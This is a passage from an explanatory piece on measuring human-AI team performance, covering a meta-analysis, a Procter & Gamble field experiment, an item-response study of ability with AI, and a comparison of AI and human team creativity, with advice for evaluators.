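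One set of experiments, which used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks, suggests that the relative strength of the partners matters. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. On bird photographs, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI again 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. That judgement would affect most of the systems in the meta-analysis, since in over 95% of them a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

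The estimated effect of combining people and AI also varied with the kind of task. It was negative for decisions among fixed options (−0.27) and positive for tasks that involved creating something (0.19). The difference was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks could itself be due to chance, because only 34 of the results came from those tasks.

These figures are largely out of date, because the experiments stop in mid-2023 and few involved a conversation with a language model. AI alone now beats people on many more tasks. If the pattern in the table still holds, human-AI teams are now more likely to do worse than the better partner would alone, even when the AI helps the person a great deal.

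In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) later re-analyzed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and attributed part of the poor result to the design of the experiments. The typical study had one session with no practice, and the median number of trials was 30. Participants typically were not told whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback, so people in the other studies had little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable.

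The estimate against the better partner was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but the evidence for a difference was weak. The evidence was stronger where the AI explained its advice, with estimates of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. The gap is still a good reason not to judge a human-AI team by its first hour together, because a short test might measure how well people guess what an unfamiliar AI can do, which would change after a few weeks of use.

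Combining human and AI judgments without conversation has a better record. Berger and colleagues note that gains are well documented when researchers combine independent judgments statistically. In medicine, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases, groups of clinicians and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone because the two made different errors. A mixed team that talks should therefore be tested against a statistical combination of its members' separate answers and have to beat it, just as a team of agents has to beat a vote.

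### A field experiment at Procter & Gamble

The best-known workplace experiment used a much easier baseline. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, had 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spend a day on real product problems from their own business units. They assigned people at random to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know the conditions rated the proposals:

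| Who worked on it | Proposals | Quality, in standard deviations | In the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 (baseline) | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

The baseline is the average person working alone without AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, which is why the AI is called a "teammate". But adding a second person to someone who already had AI raised quality by only 0.02, and the difference between pairs with and without AI could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

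The experiment had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether any team beat its AI member. This matters because many participants handed in text in which more than 75% of the sentences came from the AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that someone can keep most of the AI's sentences and still have shaped them through careful prompting and checking. The AI's share of the text is therefore not the same as its share of the result in the reliability example, although it suggests that 80% is plausible.

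The most impressive number is the 15.0% of AI-assisted pairs whose proposals reached the top tenth. A pair also uses twice as many working hours as one person. If two people each work alone with AI, the chance that at least one of them produces a top proposal is

1 − (1 − 0.077)² = 14.8%

This is practically the same as the pair's 15.0%. However, someone has to pick the better of two separate proposals, which is hard. Participants first came up with five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, and participants with AI about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. Working together may therefore be worthwhile for the selection alone, at least without AI, but the headline percentages don't show that two people and an AI gain anything from talking.

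### Ability alone and ability with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimate how good a particular person is at working with AI, separately from how well that person does alone. Neither the meta-analysis nor the field experiment measures this. They used data on 667 people from *ChatBench*, a collection of 396 multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

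The analysis uses item response theory, a standard method in educational testing. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between ability and difficulty:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

When a person's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and when ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. Riedl and Weidmann modeled each person as having two abilities, one for answering alone and one for answering with AI, and each question as having a separate difficulty for each condition. Their model predicted answers clearly better than one with a single ability per person.

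People alone averaged 55.5% accuracy, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16. In an earlier version of the paper, Riedl and Weidmann reported gains of 29 and 23 points. Both kinds of pair also did better than the stronger partner alone. The two models' scores differed by 32 points alone but by only about six when each model worked with a person, so a model's solo score can be a poor guide to what it adds to a team.

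Solo ability and ability with AI correlated at 0.34, so solo ability explained only 12% (0.34 squared) of the variation in ability with AI. Among people who had answered six questions alone, which measures solo ability more precisely, the correlation was 0.64 and solo ability explained 41% of the variation. Even then, an evaluator who knew only the members' solo scores would miss much of what they bring to a mixed team.

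AI also narrowed the differences between people, with the variance in ability falling 59%, from 1.39 when they worked alone to 0.58 with AI. If the noise in the reliability example stayed at a quarter of the original variance, this drop would lower the reliability from 0.80 to 0.63. That loss is much smaller than in the 80% case. Part of it reflects the ceiling on a multiple-choice test, where the ablest people have little room to improve. The example also assumed that AI shrinks everyone's contribution without changing how people rank. Here the ranking changed too, because working with AI drew on a partly different skill.

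The results suggest that people did not simply copy the AI's answers. On questions that both partners were likely to get wrong alone, the pairs beat the more accurate partner by 4.6 points. The people who were best at working with AI beat even the truth-wins standard by 7.0 points, although the interval runs from 0.2 to 13.5. Riedl and Weidmann then applied the method to an older dataset, in which 1,621 people received written AI advice but couldn't reply. Those people did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. The two datasets also differ in their tasks and AI systems, but the contrast does make copying a less likely explanation for the gains in conversation.

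Some people were better at working out what information the AI had and adapting their messages to it. They did better with AI but not significantly better alone, which resembles the role of social sensitivity in human groups. But the researchers scored this skill from the messages, so the scores may partly reflect skill at writing clear prompts.

All of this concerns one person working with one model. Riedl and Weidmann leave larger teams, in which two people might have to agree on what to ask the AI and whether to believe its answers, to future work. Predictions of a larger team's result should use its members' scores with AI as well as their solo scores.

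### Why one process measure won't fit both

For tasks without an answer key, an evaluator might prefer to score the conversation, but the usual measures easily mislead in mixed teams. Suppose three people send ten messages each, and an AI assistant replies to every one. The people have participated equally, so their turn variance is 0. Including the AI makes the counts 10, 10, 10 and 30, and raises the variance to 75. The variance rises because the assistant is set to reply to every message, not because the people participated less equally.

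A deeper problem with measures based on content is that the same pattern can predict success in one kind of team and not in another. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* compared 4,541 ideas from AI teams with 341 from 114 human teams. The tasks covered topics from plastic waste to an imaginary disease that spreads when people say "sorry". Human teams had three or six members and up to 12 minutes per task. Five people rated all the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing their source, and the product of the two ratings was the creativity score.

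AI teams scored, on average, 1.50 standard deviations above the human teams' average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average AI idea beats about 93% of the human ones. Nearly all of the advantage was in novelty (1.29), with no significant difference in usefulness (0.08). Most of the gap doesn't seem to require teamwork, since single agents scored 0.25 to 0.31, depending on the model, compared with 0.30 for AI teams and 0.15 for human teams.

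The researchers then converted every turn of a conversation into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. A whole discussion becomes a path through that space. In both kinds of team, ideas were more creative when the path ranged widely instead of staying near one theme. Beyond that, the patterns differed:

- **Human teams** did better when each turn followed smoothly from the last, with frequent changes of direction.
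- **AI teams** did better when they covered a broad area by a short path, and smooth transitions made no significant difference.

Human teams whose conversations were one standard deviation smoother had ideas that were 0.23 standard deviations more creative. For AI teams, the difference was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. A process score can therefore have a problem equivalent to unequal loadings. If its weights came from human teams, it would add 0.46 standard deviations to the estimated creativity of an AI team whose conversation was two standard deviations smoother than average, though the team probably doesn't have that extra creativity.

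The patterns are correlations, and the human teams talked aloud while the agents wrote, which could explain some of the difference. The study also had no mixed teams, so the weights for those teams are unknown. Averaging the human and AI weights would be a guess, because people may talk differently when an AI is listening, and the AI's text depends on what people ask it. Estimating the weights would require collecting conversations from mixed teams and relating them to results.

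### A feature of the AI is not a property of the team

Developers can give an AI member features that a good group is supposed to have, such as a memory of past projects, a directory of who knows what, or an instruction to ask for everyone's opinion. These features don't establish that the team as a whole has the corresponding properties. For example, a directory doesn't help a team whose members never open it, and it does harm if they trust an outdated entry.

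An evaluator should therefore gather separate evidence on the system's setup, the way members use each other's contributions, and the team's ability across a stated range of tasks. A log showing that people consult the directory is evidence of coordination, but a well-coordinated team could still produce poor work.

In the Procter & Gamble experiment, people from research and development who worked without AI tended to propose technical ideas, and commercial people proposed commercial ones. Pairs without AI also produced proposals that were clearly either technical or commercial, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues think reflects whichever member had more influence. Pairs with AI produced more balanced proposals. A balanced proposal from a pair without AI is some evidence that both experts influenced it, but it is hardly evidence of this when the pair used AI, because people working alone with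 AI produced equally balanced proposals.

Experiments can directly test whether a team as a whole knows who knows what. Researchers could give a team a problem that only one member can solve and record whether the others ask that member for help. Some teams would have the AI's directory of who knows what, some would have no directory, and some would have a directory with one wrong entry. If the teams with the wrong entry keep asking the wrong person, even after that person says she can't help, they are relying on the software's knowledge and haven't learned who knows what themselves.

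Changes over time also make a mixed team harder to measure. An assistant that stores earlier sessions will behave differently in the tenth week than in the first, partly because of what the team did in between. This could improve the team's performance or entrench an early mistake. The developer may also replace the underlying model overnight, which in a human group would count as a change of members. Evaluators should therefore report a mixed team's score with the date, the model version and a record of what the assistant had stored. They should repeat the test after a long interval or a large change in the model or the stored information.
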